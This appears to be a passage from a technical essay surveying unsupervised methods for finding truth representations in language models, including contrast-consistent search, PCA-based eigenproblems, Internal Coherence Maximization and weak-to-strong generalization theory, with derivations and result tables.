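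Levinstein and Herrmann discuss a further condition that might shorten the list. They cite Harding, who argues that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses it, and it can misrepresent the property. Researchers could test for use by changing the activations along a probe's direction and checking whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. This test could eliminate XORs that the model computes but never uses. It wouldn't eliminate simulated believers, because a model that predicts what Alice will say uses its representation of her opinions.

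A short list might also contain nearly identical candidates. The DeepMind team suggested that a capable model could represent an agent that shares all its beliefs except the one in question, since imagining being wrong is a useful way to reason. Restricting the search to questions on which people have no opinion, as Burns proposed, would not exclude that agent. The team considered it moderately plausible that models store their own judgements differently from the ones they simulate, which would help distinguish the two. But in 2026, *When Role-Playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* noted that researchers still had little understanding of whether adopting a persona changes a model's internal representation of truth or only its output.

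## The search rewritten as a correlation problem (2023–2025)

If many features reverse under negation, the details of a label-free method determine which one it returns. Yet the choice of method had little effect on average accuracy. Burns and colleagues found CCS only about one percentage point more accurate than principal component analysis (PCA) of the differences between paired activations. Between 2023 and 2025, several researchers worked out why the two methods perform about equally well. Both depend on how widely a probe's readings vary and on how its readings of the two texts in a pair vary together, but weigh these quantities differently.

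### Many directions, similar answers

Let *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ be the activations of a "Yes" text and its "No" text after subtracting the group averages. CCS answers "Yes" if the probe gives the "Yes" text the higher probability. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out that this happens exactly when

*w* · (*h*⁺ − *h*⁻) > 0

The probe's constant term cancels out. PCA uses the same rule, so the two methods can differ only in the direction *w*.

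In practice, CCS and PCA find very different directions. Fry and colleagues compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On five datasets, with activations from UnifiedQA's encoder and decoder, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, CCS averaged 71% accuracy and PCA 73%, but the average cosine similarity between their directions was only 0.17. CCS probes trained from different starting points had a similarity of 0.78 to one another. The accuracy of the two methods also differed much more on some models than on average. PCA scored 86% and CCS 77% on DeBERTa, while PCA scored 75% and CCS 83% on UnifiedQA's decoder.

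Fry and colleagues conclude that CCS succeeds because of the contrast pairs, and that the exact loss isn't essential. Results from untrained probes support this. Probes with random weights averaged 64% accuracy in Fry and colleagues' tests, and Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, reports an average of 75% on some easy datasets. These figures depend on using labels to choose each probe's sign. Without labels, the average would be 50%, because *w* and −*w* are equally likely to be drawn. But random directions could be this far from 50%, above or below, only if truth accounted for much of the variation in the differences within pairs. A label-free method should therefore beat random probes, which is harder than beating 50%.

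Roger also tested whether CCS finds the only accurate direction. He trained one probe, then a second with a direction perpendicular to the first, a third perpendicular to both, and so on up to 20. With UnifiedQA and probes trained on all the datasets together, accuracy was 92% for the first probe, 91% for the second, and only slightly lower for the twentieth. Roger took this as evidence of at least 20 truth-like features. Since combinations of these probes often work too, picking out the model's judgement would take at least 20 bits of information, while Burns had expected it to take one to three.

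Burns replied that the 20 probes might all be detecting one feature. Another commenter, Alex Mennen, showed how this could happen with an example in which 20 activations each contain the same truth signal plus a little noise of their own. Each activation is an accurate probe, and the 20 are perpendicular to one another. Their average is more accurate than any of them, and removing its direction removes the truth signal from all 20. Roger had similarly found that removing the direction from the average false text to the average true text reduced both CCS and supervised probes to chance.

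The two views predict different things about the probes' answers. If the probes detect different features, they should disagree about which statements are true. Two probes with accuracies of 92% and 91% can disagree on at most 17% of the questions, so easy datasets, where both probes are accurate, can't reveal much disagreement. Burns asked whether the probes' predictions differed in any meaningful way, which Roger's experiments had not measured.

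Other results make it doubtful that CCS succeeds by finding consistent probabilities. Roger found that the loss on new pairs was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that always answers 0.4. A probe with such a high loss can still be accurate, because its answer depends only on which text in the pair it gives the higher probability. Fry and colleagues found that confidence could also be misleading. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a probe on UnifiedQA's encoder gave much more confident outputs than one on its decoder, but the encoder probe was only 52% accurate, while the decoder probe was 98% accurate.

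### What the variance of the differences rewards

Let *A* = *w* · *h*⁺ and *B* = *w* · *h*⁻ be the readings of the two texts along a direction *w* of length 1. PCA chooses *w* to maximise the variance of *A* − *B*. Belrose and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, explained in 2024 what this rewards, using a standard identity:

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2Cov(*A*, *B*)

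The two variances are large when readings are far from zero, which is roughly what the confidence loss requires. The last term adds to the total when the covariance is negative, meaning that one reading tends to be high when the other is low, which is roughly what the consistency loss requires. PCA therefore has counterparts to both CCS losses, although it is defined without reference to probability or negation. The EleutherAI team started from this identity and added further terms to develop their method.

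Fry and colleagues had proposed a loss that sets the balance between these parts. It has a setting λ between 0 and 1, and training minimises

(λ − 1)Var(*A* − *B*) + λVar(*A* + *B*)

Expanding both variances gives

(2λ − 1)[Var(*A*) + Var(*B*)] + 2Cov(*A*, *B*)

At λ = 0 the method is PCA. At λ = ½ the variances drop out and only the covariance matters. At λ = 1 the loss is Var(*A* + *B*), which is smallest when the two readings cancel, so only consistency counts. When Fry and colleagues tuned λ to imitate CCS, the resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with those of CCS, compared with 0.17 for PCA. When they tuned λ for accuracy, the method averaged 76%, about four and a half points better than CCS. However, they used labels to tune λ, so this isn't yet an improvement in label-free search.

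PCA adds variance and covariance together, so a large variance can make up for a covariance of the wrong sign. Suppose that along a topic direction, each text's reading has a variance of 100 and the two readings in a pair have a correlation of +0.8. The variance of the difference is 100 + 100 − 160 = 40. If the variances along a truth direction are 2 and the correlation is −0.5, the variance of the difference is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. PCA would return the topic direction, even though topic doesn't reverse between the texts.

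### Which half of the loss matters

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) tested what each part of the CCS loss contributes. The study trained probes on layer 16 of Llama-2-7B with the full loss and with each part alone, using five datasets where CCS works well.

| Accuracy (%) | Both losses | Confidence only | Consistency only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing numbers | 100 | 100 | 66 |
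| Spanish words | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Cities | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| Film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

The confidence loss alone did almost as well as the full loss, while the consistency loss alone did little better than chance. The name "contrast-consistent search" suggests the opposite. Burns and colleagues added the confidence loss to rule out a probe that always answers 0.5.

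If the confidence term served only to rule out a probe that gives 0.5 to every text, another way of ruling it out should work equally well. A probe without a constant term can give 0.5 to every text if all its weights are zero or if it uses a direction along which the training texts don't vary. Schouten and Bloem prevented the first by fixing the length of the weight vector *w* and the second by discarding all directions without variation. With both changes, training on consistency alone averaged 64%, compared with 65% before.

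The confidence loss also favors directions along which the activations vary widely, because a probability close to 0 or 1 requires a large reading, and if *w* has a fixed length, only those directions can produce one. On film reviews, probes trained for confidence alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the direction of greatest variance in the activations, while probes trained for consistency alone had almost no component along the leading directions of variance.

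The consistency loss needs this bias because low variance alone satisfies it. Suppose a probe's readings for a pair are 0.01 and 0.02. The probabilities are about 0.5025 and 0.5050, which sum to 1.0075, so the consistency loss is only 0.00006. But both readings are positive, so the feature hasn't reversed. Schouten and Bloem conclude that a search should require relative consistency, meaning that *A* + *B* should be small compared with *A* and *B* themselves. The confidence loss achieves this indirectly, but it also favours high-variance directions when the intended feature is not one of them.

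### Two eigenproblems

Schouten and Bloem turned relative consistency into two problems that can be solved exactly, without a random starting point. The matrices Σ₁₁, Σ₂₂ and Σ₁₂ are the same as in CCA, with the "Yes" and "No" activations as the two views.

The difference form looks for the direction in which adding the two readings reduces variance by the largest amount:

minimise Var(*A* + *B*) − [Var(*A*) + Var(*B*)] = 2Cov(*A*, *B*)

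Its solutions satisfy (Σ₁₂ + Σ₂₁)*w* = λ*w*, where λ is now an eigenvalue. The direction with the most negative eigenvalue is the best candidate. Fry and colleagues' loss gives the same problem when their setting is ½.

The ratio form looks for the largest proportional reduction:

minimise Var(*A* + *B*) / [Var(*A*) + Var(*B*)]

Its solutions satisfy (Σ₁₁ + Σ₂₂ + Σ₁₂ + Σ₂₁)*w* = λ(Σ₁₁ + Σ₂₂)*w*, and the best candidate has the smallest eigenvalue.

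If truth is correlated with other features, the best direction for telling true texts from false ones can differ from the direction in which someone would have to shift a text's activations to make the model treat it as having the opposite truth value. Researchers often treat these directions as the same, but Schouten and Bloem had hoped to distinguish them. They expected the sum *A* + *B* to be useful for finding the first and the difference *A* − *B* for the second. But replacing the sum with the difference only changes the sign of the covariance, so both versions give the same directions in reverse order.

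### Correlation with one set of weights

If the two readings have the same variance *V*, and ρ is their correlation, the covariance is ρ*V*. The ratio is then

(2*V* + 2ρ*V*) / 2*V* = 1 + ρ

The ratio form therefore finds the direction along which the readings of the two texts are most negatively correlated. If the readings always cancel, ρ = −1 and the ratio is 0. If they are unrelated, the ratio is 1, and if they are always equal, it is 2. When the variances differ, the ratio is still 1 + 2Cov(*A*, *B*)/[Var(*A*) + Var(*B*)], but the second term is closer to zero than the correlation. For example, with variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of −0.9, the second term is −0.72.

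Reversing the sign of every "No" activation turns negative correlations into positive ones. The ratio form is therefore canonical correlation analysis, which Hotelling introduced in 1936, applied to *h*⁺ and −*h*⁻ with the extra requirement that both views use the same weights.

The version with shared weights was already known as correlated components analysis. In their 2018 paper of that name, Parra, Haufe and Dmochowski describe it as a way to find brain activity that different people have in common when they watch the same film. They show that, for two views, the ratio of total to within-view covariance is one plus the correlation, which is the same relation. Shared weights make sense when both views consist of the same measurements, as they do when one model processes both texts.

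Shared weights also leave fewer numbers to estimate, so chance patterns in the data matter less. Parra and colleagues tested this on brain recordings from 18 people who watched a video of just over three minutes. Separate weights for each person gave higher correlations on the data used to fit them, but only one component was statistically significant, compared with three for shared weights. On new data, shared weights gave the higher correlation for four of the first five components.

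Even with shared weights, the search can overfit when there are far fewer texts than activations. As with CCS, some *w* can then usually fit any list of answers that is half "Yes" and half "No", which makes the ratio 0 whether the answers are right or wrong. Preventing this requires more texts than activations or a further limit on the weights. The difference form is less vulnerable because it already limits the length of *w*, and a direction fitted to arbitrary answers usually has little covariance.

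### Truth against a stronger rival

An example shows how the three methods select between two features that both reverse. Suppose one activation contains truth with strength 1. For half the questions, truth adds 1 to the activation for the "Yes" text and subtracts 1 for the "No" text, and for the other half it does the opposite. Each text also has independent noise with variance 1. A second activation contains a rival feature of strength 2 that is independent of truth, such as whether a typical person would accept the text.

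For a feature of strength *s* with noise of variance *n*, each reading has variance *s*² + *n*, and the readings from the two texts have covariance −*s*². The PCA score is therefore 4*s*² + 2*n*, the difference form's eigenvalue is −2*s*², and the ratio is *n*/(*s*² + *n*).

| | Truth | Rival, noise variance 1 | Rival, noise variance 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance of each reading | 2 | 5 | 13 |
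| Covariance between the texts | −1 | −4 | −4 |
| PCA score (highest wins) | 6 | 18 | 34 |
| Difference form (lowest wins) | −2 | −8 | −8 |
| Ratio form (lowest wins) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.69 |

When both features have the same noise, all three methods choose the rival. The correlations between *h*⁺ and −*h*⁻ are 0.5 for truth and 0.8 for the rival, as in the earlier CCA example, so the ratio form makes the same mistake as CCA.

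When the rival's noise variance increases to 9, its readings become much less reliable, but its PCA score rises from 18 to 34 because PCA counts noise as variance. Independent noise doesn't affect the difference form, so it still selects the rival. Only the ratio form now selects truth. The difference form also depends on units. If the model stored truth on a scale ten times as large, noise included, truth's eigenvalue would become −200 and the difference form would select truth, while the ratio would still be 0.5.

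Burns and colleagues argued in 2022 that variance along a direction isn't a meaningful property of a network, because the network can store a feature on a larger or smaller scale without behaving differently, provided that later layers compensate. They also tried a scale-independent method, which looks for a direction along which the differences *h*⁺ − *h*⁻ form two groups, one on each side of zero, that are tight relative to the overall spread of the differences. Its average accuracy was 70.2%, almost the same as PCA's.

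If the rival direction's noise variance is 4, its ratio is 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5, the same as the truth direction's. Every mixture of the two directions then also scores 0.5, as with equal correlations in CCA, so the solutions fill a plane.

The example assumes that "Yes" is correct for half the questions. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) reports that an imbalance can cause CCS and other methods based on contrast pairs to fail. One possible reason follows from the same formulas. If "Yes" is correct for 90% of the questions, subtracting the averages leaves the truth signal with a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 instead of 1. Truth's ratio rises to 1/1.36 = 0.74, above the noisy rival's 0.69, so even the ratio form now selects the rival. This happens without any change in how the model represents either feature, and nobody can check whether the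 questions are balanced when the answers are unknown.

### Accuracy on nine datasets

Schouten and Bloem compared both eigenproblems with PCA and with 30 runs of CCS from different starting points. The first set of results comes from the activations of the token that gives the answer:

| Accuracy (%) | CCS median (range) | PCA | Difference form | Ratio form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing numbers | 100 (100–100) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
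| Spanish words | 99 (99–99) | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Cities | 99 (99–99) | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 (94–94) | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Film reviews | 87 (86–88) | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| EntailmentBank | 86 (84–87) | 82 | 84 | 86 |
| SNLI | 86 (49–90) | 77 | 82 | 73 |
| COPA | 55 (51–68) | 54 | 53 | 52 |
| RTE | 50 (46–61) | 49 | 50 | 50 |

EntailmentBank, SNLI and RTE test whether one text follows from another, and COPA tests which cause or effect of an event is more likely. On the easy datasets, every method finds much the same thing. On SNLI, the accuracy of CCS can reach 90% or fall below chance, depending on its starting point. The eigenproblems remove this dependence, but their single solution is less accurate than the best CCS runs. The ratio form was less accurate than the difference form on SNLI and close to it elsewhere, so these results don't suggest that removing the effect of scale helps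 identify truth.

The choice of token made a larger difference. When Schouten and Bloem used the full stop after the answer, PCA fell to 56% on comparing numbers, 51% on cities and 53% on Amazon reviews, while both eigenproblems scored between 93% and 99% on all three. Truth was still present, but it was no longer the direction of greatest variance. The fourth principal component was 94% accurate on comparing numbers, and the second was 97% accurate on cities and 92% on Amazon reviews. Schouten and Bloem suggest that PCA's first direction simply had high overall variance, like the topic direction in the earlier calculation. On these real datasets, negative correlation therefore picks out truth where variance fails to.

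### What the eigenvalues reveal

An eigenproblem returns a list of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly it reverses. If the contrast pairs isolate a single feature, the first eigenvalue should stand well apart from the rest. Schouten and Bloem found this pattern for Amazon reviews. The eigenvalues were more even for COPA, where two stood out, and more even still for SNLI. In general, the spectrum was flatter on the datasets where CCS gave unreliable results. This suggests that different CCS runs find different features because several reverse about equally well.

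COPA shows what the competing feature can be. A typical item describes a host who serves dinner to his guests and asks whether the more likely effect is that they were gracious or that they went hungry. The two texts in the contrast pair end in "choice 1" and "choice 2". Typical accuracy was close to chance for every method in the table, but the best CCS run reached 68%, so the activations contained some information about the answers.

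To find out what the first direction represented, Schouten and Bloem read the items with the most extreme values. Texts with high readings contained the unpleasant choice, such as "His guests went hungry" (3.2), and texts with low readings contained the pleasant one, such as "His guests were gracious" (−2.3). In an item about a smoke alarm going off, "I burnt my dinner" had a high reading and "I lit a candle" a low one. The unpleasant choice is wrong in the item about the guests and right in the one about the alarm. Items whose choices differed little in mood, such as whether a burglar broke in while the owners slept or the alarm went off, had readings near zero.

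The first direction was therefore tracking sentiment. Nobody had added sentiment to the data on purpose, unlike "Banana" or Alice's opinion. It reverses because in many items one choice happens to be nicer than the other. The second direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, and Schouten and Bloem think it probably represents truth. Its advantage over the best CCS run could be due to chance, since Burns and colleagues had only 500 COPA examples. But a CCS user would need labels to know which run was best, whereas the eigenproblem puts both directions at the top of one list.

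Choosing the second direction over the first still required outside information. People recognised sentiment by reading examples, without needing to know the correct answers, so this step could also work on questions people can't answer. Schouten and Bloem identified the second direction as truth by measuring its accuracy against the correct answers.

A flat spectrum is a sign of competing features, but a direction that clearly stands out isn't necessarily truth. In the worked example with equal noise, the difference form gives −8 for the rival and −2 for truth, so the rival would stand out. Two features that match on every training question, as truth and common belief do on simple facts, would appear as a single direction. The evidence that flat spectra go with unreliable searches comes from only nine datasets and one layer of one model.

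### Several kinds of contrast at once

The same method can look for several features deliberately. Schouten and Bloem took statements about cities and varied both the country and the word "not". For Paris, the four versions have these values:

| Statement | Truth | Claim without "not" | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Italy | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | −1 |
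| Paris is not in Italy | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Each column is the product of the other two, like the combinations of "Banana" and the label. Any two of the four statements differ in exactly two columns. Schouten and Bloem applied the difference form to all four statements together and found three perpendicular directions, which stood for truth, the claim without "not", and the wording, in that order. This replicated earlier work by Bürger and colleagues on how models represent truth and negation.

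Each of the three features reverses in four of the six possible pairs, so the pairings give none of them an advantage. Truth came first because of how the model represents it. But treating the two kinds of edit separately could distinguish truth from the other features. Adding "not" reverses truth and wording, while changing the country reverses truth and the claim without "not", so only truth reverses under both. A search that required both reversals wouldn't need labels for individual statements, but someone would still need to know that exactly one of the two countries is right.

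## Agreement among a model's own labels (2024–2026)

Contrast-consistent search and its relatives compare two readings of the same question. Random answers can pass their tests because the tests check each question separately. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025, relates answers across questions by searching for a set of labels in which a language model can predict each label from all the others. In multi-view terms, one view of a label is the text of its item, and the other is the rest of the labelled items, which show what the labels mean.

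### Scoring a set of labels

ICM uses the model's output probabilities rather than its activations. It starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. Each item is a claim followed by "I think this Claim is", and its label is "True" or "False". To score a label, the method puts the other labelled items into the prompt as worked examples and records the probability that the model gives to the label in question. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the mutual predictability of the labels:

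*P*(*D*) = Σ log *p*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all other labelled items)

Here *D* is the labelled set, and *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* are an item and its label. Random labels score badly, because random examples don't help the model predict the next label. But giving every item the same label can score very well. Wen and colleagues therefore subtract a count of logical conflicts, *I*(*D*). For example, two different answers to a maths problem can't both be true, and neither can "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". The full score is

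*U*(*D*) = α*P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*)

where α sets the weight of mutual predictability.

Three claims, adapted from an example by Wen and colleagues, show how the two parts interact:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests that check it.

Claims 1 and 2 must have opposite labels. Suppose the model gives the following probabilities, which are invented for illustration:

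| Labels of claims 1, 2 and 3 | Probability of each label given the other two | *P*(*D*) | *I*(*D*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False, True, True | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.32 | 0 |
| False, False, False | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | −0.15 | 2 |
| False, True, False | 0.6, 0.05, 0.1 | −5.81 | 0 |

(The formula counts the conflict in the second row twice, once in each order.) With α = 1, the first row wins with a score of −0.32, against −2.15 for the second. But Wen and colleagues start with α = 50, which changes these scores to −15.8 and −9.7, so the all-false labelling wins. They did find that maximising the score alone left many conflicts, and their search repairs conflicts directly:

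1. Give random labels to a few items, usually eight, and repair any conflicts.
2. Pick another item, favouring unlabelled ones that share a logical constraint with a labelled item. The search can also return to an item it has already labelled.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable given the other labelled items.
4. If this creates a conflict, try every consistent way of labelling the conflicting pair and choose the one with the highest score.
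5. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls by Δ, keep the change with probability exp(−Δ/*T*), where *T* shrinks as the search goes on.

The last step lets the search escape a poor set of labels early on. Researchers then use the finished labels as examples in a prompt or to fine-tune the model (train it further).

The starting labels matter less than they do in co-training, where starting with a rule that is worse than chance produces a reversed classifier. When Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. This is probably because the model has learned how people use the words "True" and "False", so it can distinguish a set of labels from its exact reverse, which CCS cannot do.

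### Results against gold and human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three tasks: judging solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K verification), judging answers to questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and judging which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). They fine-tuned Llama models on labels from several sources. "Gold" labels are the benchmark's own correct answers, and the human labels for Alpaca came from one annotator per item.

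| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K verification | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICM labels | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |
| Gold labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – |
| Human labels | – | – | 65.5 |
| Labels from GPT-4o | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| CCS probe | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 |

ICM nearly matched the gold labels and beat the human ones. It also beat CCS by 10 to 28 points, even though the researchers used labels to choose the best layer and sign for the CCS probe.

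*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the consistency rule behind the TruthfulQA result used the correct answers. The rule required two answers to the same question to get the same label if both were actually true or both actually false, and opposite labels otherwise. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. London, Rome and Moscow are all wrong, so a model that labeled one of them false had to label the others false too. This leak may not have contributed much, since Wen and colleagues found that ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA without any consistency rule.

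Another of their tests suggests that ICM's labels follow a concept the model already has. They took correct labels and flipped some at random until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. The ICM labels worked substantially better than these as examples in a prompt. ICM's mistakes seem to form a pattern that is easier for the model to learn from than random errors. This helps accuracy on these benchmarks, but it also means the mistakes won't average out as random ones would.

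### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chatbot. They wrote 5,000 comparisons of the form "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". The comparisons were too long for many to fit in one prompt, so they replaced prompting with fine-tuning. They split the data into parts and relabeled each part with a model trained on the others.

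A reward model, which scores replies, was trained on the resulting labels, and a version of Claude 4 Sonnet then learned to write replies that scored well. A second assistant learned from a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. When another reward model graded both assistants, their average scores were about the same. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding.

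This result is more modest than the one in the first version of the work. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, reported that an assistant based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku had beaten its human-supervised counterpart. Similarly, for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons, ICM labels were slightly better than human labels with Claude 3.5 Haiku but worse on average with Claude 4 Sonnet. People also still specified the goal by choosing the words "helpful, harmless, and honest".

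### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues designed one task to make ICM fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and always counted that one as better. The prompt asked which poem was better but didn't mention the sun. ICM did no better than guessing. Wen and colleagues say a preference for sun poems isn't salient to the model, because its concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

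I doubt low mutual predictability was the problem. Given a hundred pairs labelled by this rule, a capable model could probably infer the rule and predict the next label, so the intended labelling should score well. But other simple rules, such as preferring the longer poem, should also score well. ICM relies on the prompt to specify which concept to look for, and this prompt contained no hint that it was the sun, so a person given the same prompt would fail too.

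### Cheaper bootstrapping

Shrivastava and colleagues tested which parts of ICM account for its accuracy. They began with prompts containing a few randomly labelled examples, which alone closed 53–93% of the gap between prompting without examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones. Even badly labelled examples show the model what the task is and how to format its answers.

They then tried bootstrapping, in which the model's predictions become the examples for its next predictions:

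1. Label some items without any examples in the prompt.
2. Use eight of these, half labelled "True" and half "False", as examples for labelling new items.
3. Use 128 of the new labels as examples when answering the test questions.

Bootstrapping with a consistency repair after each round closed 83–100% of the gap. A version that used fine-tuning closed 91–99% of the corresponding gap. Neither version computes mutual predictability, which Wen and colleagues considered the most important part of ICM. Shrivastava and colleagues note that bootstrapping may still increase mutual predictability indirectly, because the model chooses each new label to fit earlier ones.

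Bootstrapping also takes much less compute. ICM has to recompute the probabilities of all existing labels whenever it considers a new one, so its compute grows with the square of the number of items. ICM took hours to label 256 items with a 70-billion-parameter model, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM's results with the published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and a user without correct answers to check against wouldn't know when to stop.

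These successes may reflect the benchmarks more than the methods. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 items to about 30,000, fine-tuning on gold labels improved by about ten points. The label-free methods mostly didn't improve, and some fell almost to chance. The researchers think that large training sets teach the model something new, whereas the label-free methods only draw out what it can already do.

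They also tested a linear probe based on mutual predictability, which performed about as well as CCS. They suggest that both methods favour probes that separate the two classes by a wide margin, which the confidence loss in CCS also rewards. Agreement among many labels may therefore add less to CCS than the accuracy table suggests.

### When a student can correct its teacher

In bootstrapping, a model learns from labels that contain its own mistakes, so it isn't obvious why the labels should improve. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies a more general problem, in which a strong "student" model learns from the labels of a weaker "teacher". Its explanation uses expansion, the condition that lets correct labels spread in co-training.

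An item's neighbours, such as paraphrases of a text, can replace the second view. Suppose a student model trained on a teacher's labels usually gives neighbours the same label, and many of the items the teacher labels wrongly have neighbours it labels correctly. To copy the teacher's mistakes, the student would then have to mislabel many of those neighbours too, disagreeing with the teacher's correct labels. A student that fits the teacher imperfectly can therefore be more accurate than one that copies it.

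More precisely, take any sufficiently large set of correctly labelled items on which the student could be right. Expansion requires that the fraction of wrongly labelled items that neighbour this set be more than *c* times the set's share of the correctly labelled items. Let α now be the teacher's error rate in one class, which must be below a half, and let *d* be the rate at which the student disagrees with the teacher. If the student always gives neighbours the same label, its error rate is at most

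*d* + α(1 − 3*c*/2)

For example, if *c* = 1, the teacher is wrong on 20% of items, and the student disagrees with the teacher on 20%, then the student is wrong on at most 10%. The full theorem adds a term for items whose neighbours get different labels from the student. A second theorem covers items that the teacher didn't label, and Lang and colleagues show that it includes Blum and Mitchell's co-training result as a special case.

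They tested the theory on film reviews. The teacher was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse was true. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained text model.

| | Estimated expansion *c* | Teacher's errors | Student's errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative reviews | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
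| Positive reviews | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |

The student corrected the teacher's errors only where expansion was strong. On reviews the teacher left unlabeled, it misclassified 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, which is much better than guessing.

Expansion helps with scattered mistakes but not with a consistent misconception. If a teacher labels the claim that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis as true, it will probably label most paraphrases as true too. The wrong labels then have few correctly labelled neighbours, and a student that treats paraphrases alike will learn the misconception. Lang and colleagues show how to check whether expansion holds using finite data, but the check requires true labels to separate the teacher's correct labels from its mistakes.

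*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyzes such rivals mathematically. A spurious correlation links a feature to the label in the training data but doesn't hold in general. The analysis splits the errors of both teacher and student into a part due to random label noise and a part due to spurious correlations. It also finds that the student learns fewer of the features involved in those correlations from the teacher when the two models encode the features differently. In bootstrapping, the teacher and student start as the same model, so the student lacks this protection.

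### Coherence as an objective

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, developed a theory that covers ICM, bootstrapping and debates between copies of a model. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

χ = log₂ *p*(*y*₁) + log₂ *p*(*y*₂ | *y*₁) + log₂ *p*(*y*₃ | *y*₁, *y*₂) + …

If the model's predictions don't depend on the order of the questions, this is the logarithm of the probability of all the answers together. Its negative is the number of bits needed to write the answers down in the most efficient code based on the model, so coherent answers are those that compress well.

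ICM's score differs in that the model predicts each label from all the others, not only the earlier ones. An example from Qiu and colleagues shows why this can matter. Someone has mayonnaise on both a burger and fries with probability 0.3. Otherwise, they choose mustard or another sauce for the burger and ketchup or another sauce for the fries, with probability 0.175 for each of the four combinations. Mayonnaise on both has the highest coherence, −1.74 against −2.51 for each other combination, although mustard is more common on burgers.

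Now suppose we reduce the probability of mayonnaise on both to 0.01 and raise each of the other pairs to 0.2475. The coherence of the mayonnaise pair falls to −6.64, well below the −2.01 of the others. But its mutual predictability is still perfect, because mayonnaise on one food implies mayonnaise on the other. In every other pair, each choice gives the other a probability of 0.5. An unlikely set of labels can therefore have the highest mutual predictability if each label strongly predicts the others. ICM's search partly compensates by choosing the model's most probable label at each step.

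Coherence does take the probability of the whole set into account, but the accuracy guarantee still requires labels. Qiu and colleagues consider a method that balances accuracy on *N* labelled questions against coherence. With probability at least 1 − δ, its accuracy on all the questions is at least

1 − √[(2*G* + 2 log₂(1/δ))/*N*]

where *G* is twice the number of bits needed to write down the correct answers, plus about 1.44. If the correct answers take 100 bits, guaranteeing 90% accuracy with 95% confidence requires about 41,000 labels. With no labels, the bound guarantees nothing.

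They also prove that a lower bound on worst-case accuracy is highest for the model closest to the process that produces the correct answers. They therefore recommend pretrained models, while stressing that a higher bound needn't mean better results in practice. But a pretrained model approximates the process that produces human text, and that text matches the correct answers only where people write what is true.

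Checking coherence can still reveal some errors that a model misses when it judges answers separately. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest and deliberately misleading solutions to hard maths problems, in groups of about five on related topics. When a model with only 0.6 billion parameters scored the solutions one at a time, it gave the misleading ones higher probabilities, but the honest solutions did more to make one another predictable. Qiu and colleagues caution that mistakes a model makes unprompted might not show the same pattern. Mistakes that come from one misconception could be as coherent as the truth.

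### Can a false labelling be just as predictable?

Mutual predictability excludes most of the labellings that satisfy CCS, because the model can't predict an arbitrary list of answers from examples. But it allows any rule that the model can infer from labelled items and apply to new ones. "What a typical person would say" is such a rule, and a model gets plenty of practice at applying it from human text.

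Suppose truth and common opinion differ on 10 of 100 claims. If the model predicts each true label from the others with probability 0.9, the mutual predictability of the true labels is 100 × log 0.9 = −10.5. If it predicts each common-opinion label from the others with probability 0.95, that labelling gets a higher score of −5.1. Both labellings can satisfy the same logical rules, since people who prefer A to B don't also prefer B to A. Adding more claims of the same kind would widen the gap.

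The experiments give some evidence that this doesn't always happen. In the test on bloggers' gender, a model using ICM's labels was far more accurate than people, so it can't simply have given the answers those people would give. On TruthfulQA it mostly rejected popular misconceptions, but an informed person would too, so this test can't separate truth from educated opinion.

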